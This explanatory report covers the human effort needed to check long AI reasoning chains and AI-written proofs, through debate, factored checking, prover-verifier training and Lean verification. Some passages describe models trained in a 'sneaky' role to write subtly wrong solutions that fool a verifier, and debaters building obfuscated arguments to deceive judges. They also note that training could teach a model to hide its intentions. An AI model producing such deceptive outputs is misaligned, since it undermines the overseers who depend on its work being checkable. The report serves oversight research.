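Solutions to competition problems were longer than those to school problems in physics and biology, shorter in mathematics, and almost the same length in chemistry. Across all four subjects, solutions averaged 21.3 steps for competition problems and 20.5 for school problems, a difference of 4%.

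The gap is larger in the training set that Ai and colleagues built with AI-written labels, where competition solutions averaged 22 steps and school solutions 17. But the competition problems covered only mathematics and physics, while almost two-thirds of the school solutions were in chemistry and biology. Biology had the shortest solutions in the test set, so the mix of subjects may explain part of the gap.

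Failed attempts can be shorter on harder problems. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6's failed attempts averaged 101,700 tokens on problems with known solutions and 73,900 on the hardest problems. The researchers suspect that models give up sooner when a problem is very hard.

Harder problems probably increase total checking time more by making each step slower to check than by adding steps. An auditor should therefore estimate the time per step separately for each kind of problem, and use length only to compare chains for the same kind of problem.

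Some chains are also much longer than average. The longest solution in the *ProJudge* test set has 470 steps. It would take as long to read as 23 average-length solutions if the reader looks back twice per step, and as long as 187 if the number of look-backs per step grows along the chain. Some extremely long outputs may come from a model stuck repeating itself, a fault that Ai and colleagues told annotators to look for. A quick look at the longest chains before setting the budget would catch these.

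The effort also depends on where errors fall in the chain. Ai and colleagues found that the first error of most types tended to come in the first four steps or so and became less common later, but errors of reasoning became more frequent in later steps. If this holds for current models, the hardest errors to catch are concentrated where readers are most tired and looking back through the chain takes longest.

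### Timing people

Nobody seems to have published a study that times people checking reasoning chains of clearly different lengths, so how effort grows with length is unmeasured. The available timing experiments vary how the reasoning is displayed on the screen.

The most useful of these studies is *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). It analyzed results from 125 undergraduates, who each judged ten solutions to grade-school mathematics problems, nine of them with a planted error. All the solutions had four to seven steps. The researchers left out longer ones because they might have overburdened the participants.

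With plain text, participants spent 64.7 seconds on a solution, or about 12 seconds a step, and judged 73.5% of solutions correctly. Given the mix of right and wrong solutions, they must have missed between 18% and 29% of the flawed ones. The reliability model's miss rate of 0.3 is therefore not especially pessimistic, even for short and easy material.

The time needed to check each step of these solutions is a poor guide to the time needed for hard ones. The first grading in *Hard2Verify* took almost ten minutes a step, about 50 times as long. Those steps were both larger and more difficult, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and difficulty.

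Another format in the experiment showed the solution as a diagram, with arrows from each value to the results that depend on it. Participants who used it judged 85.6% of solutions correctly and found the exact wrong step 85.2% of the time, compared with 66.1% for plain text. They took 57.9 seconds, which was not significantly different from the time for plain text. A diagram might help more with long chains, where finding earlier results is a bigger part of the work, or it might become too tangled to read, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. *HoT* (2025), another timed experiment, compared plain chains with ones that highlight the facts they take from the question, and did not compare lengths either.

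An auditor can measure the growth in a pilot. The same checkers should read chains of about 10, 30 and 100 steps, in random order, on problems of similar difficulty and with errors planted at the same rate. If a chain of n₁ steps takes time T₁ and a longer one of n₂ steps takes T₂, the growth exponent is:

b = ln(T₂/T₁) / ln(n₂/n₁)

An exponent of 1 means time grows in proportion to length, and an exponent of 2 means doubling the length quadruples the time. Between 10 and 100 steps, the model with two look-backs per step gives an exponent of exactly 1, and the model in which the number of look-backs per step grows gives 1.44. The pilot should also record the miss rate at each length, since checkers who keep a steady pace on long chains may be looking back too little.

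The result holds only for the range of lengths in the pilot. If look-backs grow as in the second model, an auditor who measured an exponent of 1.44 and applied it to a 1,000-step chain would plan 325 hours for a reading that takes 868. The pilot should therefore include at least one chain about as long as those in the real audit, even though reading it may take several days.

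## Whether checking single steps is enough to judge the whole

Very long chains are so slow to check because checkers have to look back through the text. In the model where look-backs grow along the chain, one reading of 1,000 steps takes 868 hours. If checkers could judge each step on its own, at two minutes a step, the same chain would take 33 hours. A hundred people could share the work and finish in 20 minutes, and none of them would have to understand the whole argument.

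### The case for working in pieces

Stuhlmüller and Byun argued for this approach in a 2022 essay on supervision for Ought. They see the fundamental problem as reducing a long task to short ones that each make sense independently, which is known as factored cognition. In one of their examples, a person deciding whether to take iron supplements can search for studies, check whether each one is a randomized trial with an acceptable risk of bias and participants similar to them, and then combine the studies that pass. Many people can learn to recognize a randomized trial, though few can review a medical literature. Dividing up the task is itself a task, so a model can propose the division and a person can check it.

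The approach would help most where results come too late to learn from, as with forecasts over several decades. Stuhlmüller and Byun also expected strong pressure against it, because developers can nearly always improve a system's score by training all its parts together on that score, even though the parts then gradually lose any meaning of their own. The idea is now also called MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), according to a 2025 update to the post *Thoughts on process based supervision*.

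Checking each step is enough to show that the conclusion follows from what was given at the start, however long the chain is, if two conditions hold. Each step must follow from the statements it cites, and each of those statements must be either given at the start or the conclusion of an earlier step that someone has checked. Lean checks formal proofs this way. But this works only if each step states everything it relies on and terms keep the same meaning throughout, and ordinary prose seldom meets either requirement.

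### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought (2020) tested the approach on people in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. In either case, the expert then argued for the claim, supporting it with subclaims and each subclaim with short quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument.

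Each judge saw a single step. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the main claim would be if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and the researchers accepted a claim only if all its steps passed. For comparison, other judges saw the claim alone, or the claim with quotations but no subclaims.

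| What judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 |
| Claim with quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 |
| Claim split into subclaims, one step per judge | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 |

People who saw only the claim were guessing. With subclaims, people accepted only one false claim (a 4% miss rate) but rejected more than half of the true ones. The difference between one level of argument and two is too small to be meaningful in a sample of this size.

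Even these modest results depend on passing scores that the researchers chose for each row after they had the data, to keep false acceptances low. In the last row, a step passed if roughly the most skeptical judge gave it more than 23%. Under a more ordinary rule, requiring about three-quarters of the judges to give a step more than 50%, the method accepted 12 true claims and nine false ones, with a miss rate of 36%. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, so small changes in the rule changed the results considerably.

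The experiment did not save effort either. The two-level arguments took 1,552 judgments, or about 32 per claim. At a minute each, that is half an hour of work on a claim about a review that one person could read in about five minutes. Ought hoped the method would be worth the effort on whole collections of books, with deeper arguments, but this experiment can't show whether it would. Ought's staff wrote both the claims and the arguments, and chose claims that suited two levels.

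### What single-step checks miss

In eight of the nine false claims that passed under the ordinary rule, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One of these claims was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread worldwide despite a ban in China. The subclaims established that the film made political statements and that the reviewer was excited to see it spread, but not that the reviewer was excited because of the politics. The reviewer actually cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The second expert could reply only with quotations, which can't show that something is missing.

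Claims were also hard to check when the relevant context was spread across a text. For example, one claim said that the activists described in a review were in high school. The review called them "rich kids angry at their parents", but details scattered through it made clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. No short passage was enough to show this by itself.

Mathematical chains can fail in similar ways. A checker who sees only the last two steps of the x² = 3x example will approve a false conclusion. An omitted case can be even harder to detect by checking single steps. Suppose a chain is meant to prove that n² + 1 is never a multiple of 5. It correctly handles numbers that leave remainders of 0, 1 and 4 on division by 5, then ends with the claim that the proof is complete. Three checkers who each read one case would find nothing wrong, yet n = 2 gives 5. To catch the error, someone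 has to check whether the cases cover every number.

A lemma (a result proved for later use) can also lose its conditions when it is reused. For positive a and b, the average of the two is at least √(ab). If step 12 proves this and step 90 applies it to numbers that might be negative, a checker who sees the lemma without the word "positive" has no reason to object. But the lemma fails for a = b = −1, where the average is −1 and the square root is 1. The meaning of a word can also change between steps. A chain might call a drug effective because it lowers blood pressure, and later rely on a finding that effective drugs prevent strokes, where "effective" means something stricter.

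An auditor can reduce these risks by attaching to each step the definitions, conditions and earlier results it uses. But gathering them means looking back through the chain, which checking single steps was supposed to avoid. A model can gather them easily, though a person then has to check that nothing is missing.

Barnes and Christiano ran into two of these problems in 2020 while testing debate (*Debate update*), a proposal in which two AI models defend rival answers to a question and a person decides who wins. The debaters break the argument into smaller claims, choose one they disagree about, and repeat the process on that claim until the dispute is small enough for the person to settle. In the tests, people played the AI models and argued about physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics.

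Dishonest debaters sometimes made claims that were all true but misleading together. The researchers therefore let debaters dispute both the claims in a round and whether those claims supported the answer. The second kind of dispute is needed to catch an omitted case. It also catches chains whose steps are valid but make no progress toward an answer, like the long neutral runs in PRM800K.

Other dishonest debaters used ambiguous terms and later chose whichever meaning suited them. For AI debaters, the remedy was to save a copy of the model when it made a statement and let the opponent question that copy, which had no access to the later debate. Auditors can similarly give a model the chain up to the point where a term first appears, ask what the term means, and compare the answer with how later steps use it.

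### Errors that nobody can locate

Barnes and Christiano found no remedy for a third tactic, the obfuscated argument. This is a long argument for a false conclusion in which nearly every step is right. Neither debater knows where the mistake is, so even an opponent who is sure the conclusion is false can't point it out.

They show how to build one in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is equally likely to be true or false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. If A is true, it is the second, and if A is false, it is the first. The debater then splits each assertion in two, using a new statement that is also equally likely to be true or false. To defend A, for example, the debater picks B and asserts "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". Exactly one of the four resulting assertions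 is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one.

After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 assertions, and still only one is false. The next table shows what a checker learns by testing some of them at random, assuming each test takes five minutes and the checker makes no mistakes. The last column is for a checker who started with even odds that the argument was sound and has found no false assertions.

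| Assertions checked | Hours | Chance of finding the false one | Confidence that the argument is sound, if all were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4 | 5% | 51% |
| 512 | 43 | 50% | 67% |
| 973 | 81 | 95% | 95% |

Half a day of faultless checking raises the checker's confidence that the chain is sound from 50% to 51%. Testing all 1,024 assertions would find the error, but real checkers also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged 1% of the sound assertions, they would raise about ten false alarms alongside the one real error.

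Random checks work much better on an argument that contains many errors. If 5% of its assertions were false, 50 checks would find at least one false assertion 92% of the time. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument checked this way only if it is small or if it fails only when many of its steps fail.

The judge can't dismiss every long argument in which the opponent fails to find a fault, because an honest debater may need a long argument too. A dishonest opponent can say that each step has a small chance of being wrong and that one of them probably is. Two honest arguments in the physics debates had reached about 30 claims with less than half of the argument written out. If a judge were 99% sure of each of 30 claims, and the doubts were independent, the judge would be only 74% sure that all of them were true.

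A simpler example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that mathematicians know is the product of two primes, though nobody has published them. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some X and none above X, and is therefore prime. The opponent can show with a standard test that the number is not prime, but can't say which half of the argument is false without knowing something about where the factors lie. Barnes and Christiano didn't consider this example a real threat, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on a failed search for factors. They were more worried about the physics arguments, which had no such warning sign.

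When an auditor has the complete written chain and a single error is fatal, obfuscation is mainly a reason not to rely on a small random sample of steps. But reading every step isn't always possible. The 2024 post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument broken into steps that people can judge may be far too long for an AI to write, although the version that another AI could judge is short.

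In these experiments, people were trying to deceive a judge, so the results do not show how often a model would produce such an argument, either deliberately or because training rewarded it for convincing people.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which the opponent does not have to find the error. One model, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The two repeat this with the chosen subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge. At the start, the estimator also gives the main claim a probability, and the prover gets a small reward that is larger on average the more probable the estimator considers the prover's answer. After that,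 the prover gains points only by correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's errors.

Suppose the prover splits a false claim into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither model can identify which. The estimator can assign every subclaim an equal chance of being the only false one. Each subclaim then has a 90% probability of being true, while the main claim has a probability of zero. If the prover picks a subclaim at random and disputes the 90% as too low, and a person judges that subclaim next, the prover gains 0.1 points nine times in ten and loses 0.9 points one time in ten, for an average gain of zero. The prover also gets no opening reward, because the estimator gave the main claim zero probability, so it gains nothing on average by hiding the error.

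Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under these rules, an honest prover can secure a positive score if its argument meets certain conditions. They also prove that against a dishonest prover, there is always an estimator that keeps the score low on average, even if the argument does not meet those conditions. The estimator needs computing power comparable to the prover's, provided each split is small. The bound on its computation is multiplied by 8 for every subclaim in a split, which comes to a factor of 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten.

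The honest prover must be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in the subclaims have a limited effect on the main claim. If each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the answer to the main claim may change with probability at most ρ·ε, where a small ρ means a stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of claiming that most studies support a drug when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means reversing a quarter of the favorable studies. If a random quarter were wrong, each favorable study would have a 1/4 chance of being wrong (ε = 1/4) and the conclusion would be certain to change, so ρ is 4, however many studies there are.

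A chain in which every step must be right is much less stable. If q subclaims must all be true, and each is wrong with probability ε but no two are wrong at once, errors change the conclusion with probability q·ε, so ρ equals q. Halving a chain of 1,024 steps until one step remains takes ten rounds, each with a ρ of 2. The number of debates needed before training gets a useful signal grows as ρ to the power of the number of rounds, here 2¹⁰, or 1,024. That is as many debates as the chain has steps, so the method saves nothing on an ordinary proof.

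Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that mathematical proofs may not be stable. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence. It is not yet clear how many real questions have stable arguments.

The guarantees also concern averages over many debates during training. They give a model a reason to answer correctly in general, but an auditor can't use them to tell whether a particular chain is right. The paper is theoretical, and it leaves open what happens if human judges make systematic mistakes. Its history also shows how hard long arguments are to check. The main theorem in an earlier version was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three researchers found and fixed the error.

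### Training models to write checkable solutions

Developers can also try to make the steps easier to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first studied what happens without such an effort by training a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics and rewarding only correct answers. Its solutions grew longer as it solved each problem in several ways, and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right. Stuhlmüller and Byun had predicted much the same loss of meaning.

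They then trained a second version against a much smaller model, the verifier, whose initial training had used about a thousandth as much computing power. The verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. The large model earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated as correct, but in its "helpful" role the solutions had to be right, and in its "sneaky" role they had to be wrong. Each new verifier also trained on the sneaky solutions from earlier rounds, so earlier ways of fooling it stopped working.

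In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the sneaky solutions became subtler. In one example, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna. An early sneaky solution calculates 5 × 9 as 36. A later one multiplies 3 by 5 instead of 3 by 3 to get Shawna's age, and the remaining steps follow correctly from that to give 75.

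To test whether solutions that were clear to a small model were also clear to people, the researchers had 75 contractors judge them, with 45 seconds for each and no calculator or scratch paper. The limit was tight, since undergraduates in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues took about 65 seconds on similar solutions. After excluding four contractors who did no better than chance, the researchers had 15,983 judgments. Contractors made nearly twice as many errors on solutions from the model trained only for correct answers as on those from the starting model. As training against the verifier continued, they judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately, and by the end they did as well as on the starting model's solutions.

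According to OpenAI, the legible model's accuracy improved only half as much in training as that of the model rewarded for answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports that the legible model ended up solving 60% of problems, while the other model solved 80%. Researchers call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax.

The legible model's lower accuracy can cancel the benefit of legibility to an auditor. On 1,000 problems, the legible model would get 400 wrong and the other model would get 200 wrong. If checkers misjudge 15% of the legible model's solutions and 30% of the other model's, they accept 60 wrong solutions from each. They also accept 510 right solutions from the legible model and 560 from the other. If a model were both legible and 80% accurate, they would accept 30 wrong solutions and 680 right ones.

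Kim and Lee try to get both by having one model solve the problem and a second, the translator, rewrite the solution so that a small verifier can check it. The solver got 57.0% of test problems right and the translator's versions got 56.9%, while a model trained with a method like Kirchner and colleagues' got 22.3%. The models were small and old, and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to judge.

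A translation, like a summary, may repair or hide errors in the original. Kim and Lee measure faithfulness only by whether the final answer stays the same. They note that when the solver is wrong, a faithful translator's task is in effect to mislead the verifier into accepting a wrong answer. An auditor would therefore have to rely on the verifier or their own reading to reject the translation.

These results don't show how well the method works on long chains. Both experiments used grade-school problems, and the training requires problems with known answers. The results also depended on the verifier's size. Training became unstable when the verifier had used a ten-thousandth of the large model's computing power, and a verifier as large as the model did not become harder to fool.

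### When the written steps are not the real reasoning

A solution is legible, as Kirchner and colleagues define the term, if a reader can verify it without considering how the model reached it. They suggest leaving the model's reasoning alone and training a separate translator, partly because pressure to make the reasoning look good could teach a model to hide its intentions. Barnes and Christiano make the related point that in a debate, even an honest expert may have to present an argument unlike the reasoning that convinced them, because that reasoning relied on intuitions a layperson can't check.

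A gap between the written steps and the model's real reasoning matters little for a proof, because the proof's validity does not depend on how the model found it. The gap matters a great deal when an auditor wants to know why a model recommended a plan.

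## Checking mathematical proofs: referees and proof checkers

Mathematicians have two ways to check a proof. Referees can read it, or someone can write it in a formal language so that a program called a proof checker can test every inference. Refereeing takes time from people who know the subject, and there may be only a few of them. Formal checking used to take even longer, because people had to write out every detail by hand. AI models now do much of that writing, so people can concentrate on checking whether the formal version states the right theorem.

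### The Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler conjectured that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the one grocers use to stack oranges, which fills about 74%. Thomas Hales announced a proof in 1998, with about 300 pages of text and a large amount of computer calculation. The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, gave it to a panel of 12 referees. According to *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2017), by Hales and 21 co-authors, the chief referee reported after four years that he was 99% certain the proof was correct, but that the panel had been unable to certify it completely. The journal still published the proof in 2005.

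Nobody seems to have recorded how many hours the referees spent. If each gave the proof a tenth of their working time, the panel spent about five person-years.

Hales wanted to remove the remaining doubt with a formal proof, which he expected to take about 20 person-years. The project ran from 2003 to 2014, during which Hales and his colleagues published a list of errors in the original text, none of them fatal. At 2,000 hours a year and $85 an hour, the wage used above in the budget for hard solutions, 20 person-years would cost $3.4 million. On these rough figures, the formal proof took four times as much work as refereeing, but it settled the question, and anyone with a computer can repeat the check.

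### Nine readers for one proof

Refereeing can still work well when an AI result gets a lot of attention. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows more slowly than n^(1+δ) for every fixed δ above zero. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the conjecture by constructing an infinite family of arrangements with n^(1+δ) such pairs for some fixed δ above zero.

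noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes how OpenAI sent the proof privately to independent mathematicians. Nine of them, including Noga Alon and Tim Gowers, signed a 19-page companion paper. Another of the nine, Will Sawin, later showed that δ can be 0.014.

The readers learned more than whether the proof was correct. According to Quanta Magazine, mathematicians substantially improved the result within weeks, and related techniques were used to solve other important problems within days.

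The number of hours spent on this check is not public. If each of the nine specialists spent one week on it, the check took nine person-weeks. That is reasonable for a famous problem, but few results are likely to get nine specialists.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems. If nine experts spent a week checking the work on each of the 372 problems, the total would be 3,348 person-weeks, or about 70 person-years.

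Each result took the model three hours on average. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) take this to mean three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they very roughly estimate at 1 to 20 million tokens and $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published its prompts and a condensed account of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. For the rest, a checker has only the finished manuscript.

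The first errors came to light within a day of the manuscripts' release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a single sign error. 凤凰网's *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026) ("$15 million! OpenAI and Anthropic ask mathematicians to mark AI's exam papers") explains that a term should have been −1 by the paper's own convention, but the model used +1. With the correct sign, a count that the model had calculated as zero was nonzero, and a theorem the proof relied on did not apply. The other two manuscripts used the same construction.

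OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts that day, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the release, but this is not an estimate of the error rate because hardly anyone had had time to read the rest.

Some of the manuscripts also depend on others. One gives a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results in the release, so even if a referee approves all 62 pages, the theorem is not established until those results are checked too. It makes sense to start with the manuscripts that many others rely on, because an error there would affect the most results.

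Nobody appears to have published a count of the manuscripts experts have read in full. The best-documented checks are formal. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Verge, gives OpenAI's figure of 300 main results formalized in Lean, out of the 719 manuscripts left after the withdrawals. *The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) gives 162. The lower figure may be a count of problems rather than manuscripts, since the shares are similar: 162 is 44% of 372 problems, and 300 is 42% of 719 manuscripts. On either count, more than half the release had no formal proof and needed human readers.

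On October 15, the Simons Foundation, OpenAI and Anthropic committed $15 million in funding and resources to help mathematicians check, understand and extend AI results. 凤凰网 reports that the foundation will spend the money on workshops, conferences and similar activities, and that Anthropic's $5 million share includes computing and access to Claude.

theHigherGeometer (2026), a commenter on the social network Mathstodon, worked out that OpenAI's $5 million comes to about $7,000 per paper, or perhaps seven days of an expert consultant's time. For the 62-page proof, seven eight-hour days would allow 54 minutes a page. The annotators and reviewers in *Hard2Verify* needed 16 minutes for each step of an olympiad solution, so 54 minutes would cover only three or four such steps. Seven days for every manuscript would total about 21 person-years, roughly what Hales expected to need for one formal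 proof. By contrast, generating all 372 results cost at most about $372,000 on the estimate by Leech and colleagues, although the most expensive results may have needed far more computing than the average.

### The shortage of attention

DeMillo and Lipton object to the release itself. They argue that producing an argument now takes almost no effort, while verifying, absorbing and judging the value of one takes as much as ever. A company that publishes hundreds of proofs at once is in effect asking mathematicians to drop their own research and sort through its output. This objection extends a 1979 paper they wrote with Alan Perlis, in which the three argued that people come to believe a theorem through a social process of reading, criticizing, generalizing and using it.

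The Association for Human Mathematics has also complained: "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done" (Euronews, *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation*, 2026). Checking is unattractive work even when it is paid. Lauren Williams, a Harvard mathematician who helps run First Proof, a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task".

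DeMillo and Lipton want the companies that produce proofs to carry the burden. They suggest that a company choose one theorem, submit an abstract to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society, and send someone who can defend the result and its definitions before mathematicians. This would limit the number of results and put the company's reputation at stake. But they note that the society accepts all reasonable abstracts and that acceptance does not certify correctness. A talk can show whether experts find a result interesting, but someone would still have to read a long proof afterwards.

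In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) agrees about the shortage. Writing two months before the release, he expected AI proofs to accumulate faster than people could verify them, write them up readably, referee them or work them into the theory of a field. He proposes protecting expert time with automatic filters, which could, for example, flag submissions that lack adequate verification or attribution. He doesn't believe journals can do without human referees.

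Trombetti (2026), in *ProofForum*, proposes a public site where mathematicians can receive credit for finding and repairing gaps in AI proofs and for simplifying the proofs. Refereeing is mostly anonymous and unpaid, so credit might attract more checkers. The site could also increase the number of proofs that need checking, since Trombetti posted AI-generated solutions to problems in group theory without checking every detail himself.

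DeMillo and Lipton seem right that expert attention is the limiting resource, but they go too far when they claim that a proof nobody can read has essentially no use. Someone who needs to know whether a theorem is true benefits from a reliable yes or no, even if they learn nothing else from the proof.

### Letting a model look for errors first

AI models can save referees some of this work by finding mistakes before a paper reaches them. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Tim Gehrunger describes a study he and four colleagues did for MathArena. They had GPT-6.1 Sol extract the main theorems and search for explicit counterexamples to them in papers from arXiv, a site where researchers post papers before refereeing. They then had each counterexample verified and classified by severity.

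| Most serious finding | 656 papers, January 2025 to July 2026 | 137 papers, August and September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 35.7% | 60.6% |
| Gap in the literal wording, but the intent is clear | 27.9% | 21.9% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30.5% | 16.1% |
| Major error in a central claim | 5.95% | 1.46% |

The fall in major errors is less certain than it looks. Major errors appeared in 39 of 656 papers before August and 2 of 137 afterwards, and with so few later cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 5%. The rise in papers with no counterexample, from 234 of 656 to 83 of 137, is much more certain.

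Gehrunger thinks the likely explanation is that some authors had already run an AI check and fixed the errors it found. He also raises the less comforting possibility that more of the recent papers are partly AI-generated, and that models may be worse at spotting errors in arguments that models wrote. Over a quarter of papers in the later period acknowledged AI use.

A counterexample shows that a theorem is false, so searching for counterexamples can't detect a faulty proof of a true theorem. A referee still has to look for such errors.

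### How Lean checks a proof

Formal checking goes back to the mathematician David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) sets out. Under this definition, a proof is a list of formal statements. Each statement B must either be an axiom of logic or follow from two earlier statements of the form "A" and "A implies B". Checking such a list takes patience but no insight. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who has submitted a paper written strictly this way.

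Lean makes proofs of this kind practical, using a richer set of rules than Hilbert's. A person or a model states a theorem and then writes a proof, usually with high-level commands that fill in routine steps. Lean expands these commands into a proof with every inference spelled out. A small program called the kernel then checks each inference against fixed rules and accepts the theorem only if every inference passes.

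Lean's kernel would reject step 1 of the chain that solves x² = 3x by dividing by x. The cancellation rule in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, requires a proof that the factor is not zero, and the chain doesn't include one.

DeMillo and Lipton mistakenly list the model's reasoning among the things a mathematician must trust before accepting a Lean proof. If the model reasons badly and the kernel works properly, the proof fails.

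People still have to check what the kernel takes as given:

- **The statement** has to express the intended theorem.
- **The definitions** it uses have to match what mathematicians mean by those words.
- **The axioms** have to be the standard ones. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. The list also reveals any use of "sorry", a placeholder that lets an author leave a gap.

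The two methods therefore require different work from people:

| | Refereeing | Formal checking |
|---|---|---|
| What people read | The whole argument | The statement, definitions and list of axioms |
| Who can do it | Specialists in the subject | People who know the subject and can read Lean |
| Effect of a longer proof | More reading | More computing, but no more reading if the statement stays the same |
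| Typical undetected error | A gap in the argument | A statement that differs from the intended theorem |

### Seventeen million lines

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows how far formal checking can separate the human effort needed to verify a proof from the proof's length. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the points where the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which govern how the prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude.

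According to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks. At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours, or 24 working years, to read it.

A version of 76,000 lines followed on November 25. Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that his own computer checks confirmed both versions, along with a more general result about related functions. At ten seconds a line, just reading the shorter version would take 211 hours, or about five working weeks, but a small team could now study the whole proof.

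A person needs to read only a few lines, however, to know that the theorem is true. The Riemann hypothesis states that every zero of the zeta function has real part 1/2, apart from the known zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The only difficult term is the zeta function, which Mathlib already defines. A reader who distrusts the definition can look up two theorems in the library that together rule out any other function. One shows that the function equals the textbook sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … wherever the real part of s is greater than 1. The other shows that it is differentiable everywhere except at s = 1.

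OpenAI's October release included a 199-page proof that the zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8, which is a weaker result than the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and colleagues note that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, which leaves little room for misstating the result. Someone outside OpenAI also repeated the Lean check.

### When the formal statement is wrong

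Many research results use concepts that no library contains yet, so someone has to write new definitions. A small mistake in one can turn the intended theorem into a different one, which the kernel will accept if the proof is valid.

Lean's conventions can cause such slips. For natural numbers, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. Suppose a theorem is meant to show that two natural numbers a and b always differ by less than 10, and its formal statement is a − b < 10. If a = 5 and b = 500, Lean calculates a − b as 0, so the inequality holds even though the numbers are 495 apart.

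A statement can also have assumptions that contradict each other. No prime number is divisible by 4, so a theorem that begins "let p be a prime divisible by 4" can be proved whatever its conclusion. The kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem would be worthless because it applies to no number.

Definitions are harder to review, since people may not know precisely what they mean. DeMillo and Lipton give the example of Leonhard Euler's 18th-century claim that a solid with flat faces satisfies V − E + F = 2, where V, E and F are the numbers of corners, edges and faces. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a solid shaped like a picture frame gives 0, and a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 4. Mathematicians took about a century to settle which solids the formula covers. DeMillo and Lipton expect AI-written definitions to raise the same kind of problem, at a scale nobody can keep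 up with.

*FORMALTCS* gives some idea of how often AI-written formal statements need correcting. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALTCS*, took one central result from each of 143 recent papers in theoretical computer science and produced a formal statement and proof of it in Lean. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the drafts, and five experts with PhD-level backgrounds checked them. The experts made substantive changes to the following shares:

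| What the model drafted | Share experts revised |
|---|---|
| Formal statement of the theorem | 31% |
| Outline of the formal proof | 24% |
| Formal proof | 15% |
| Summary of the proof in prose | 13% |

The formal statement needed correction twice as often as the proof, so the part that people have to read is also the part where models most often make mistakes. An auditor who relied on the kernel alone would miss errors in the statement. If the statements of OpenAI's 300 formalized results needed correction as often, about 93 would have been faulty at first. This comparison is rough, partly because OpenAI may have used a better model. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's paper on an earlier set of results, also says that the company's staff helped to formalize those proofs and took responsibility for their correctness. But four days after the October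 release, according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed that its formal statements matched the original problems.

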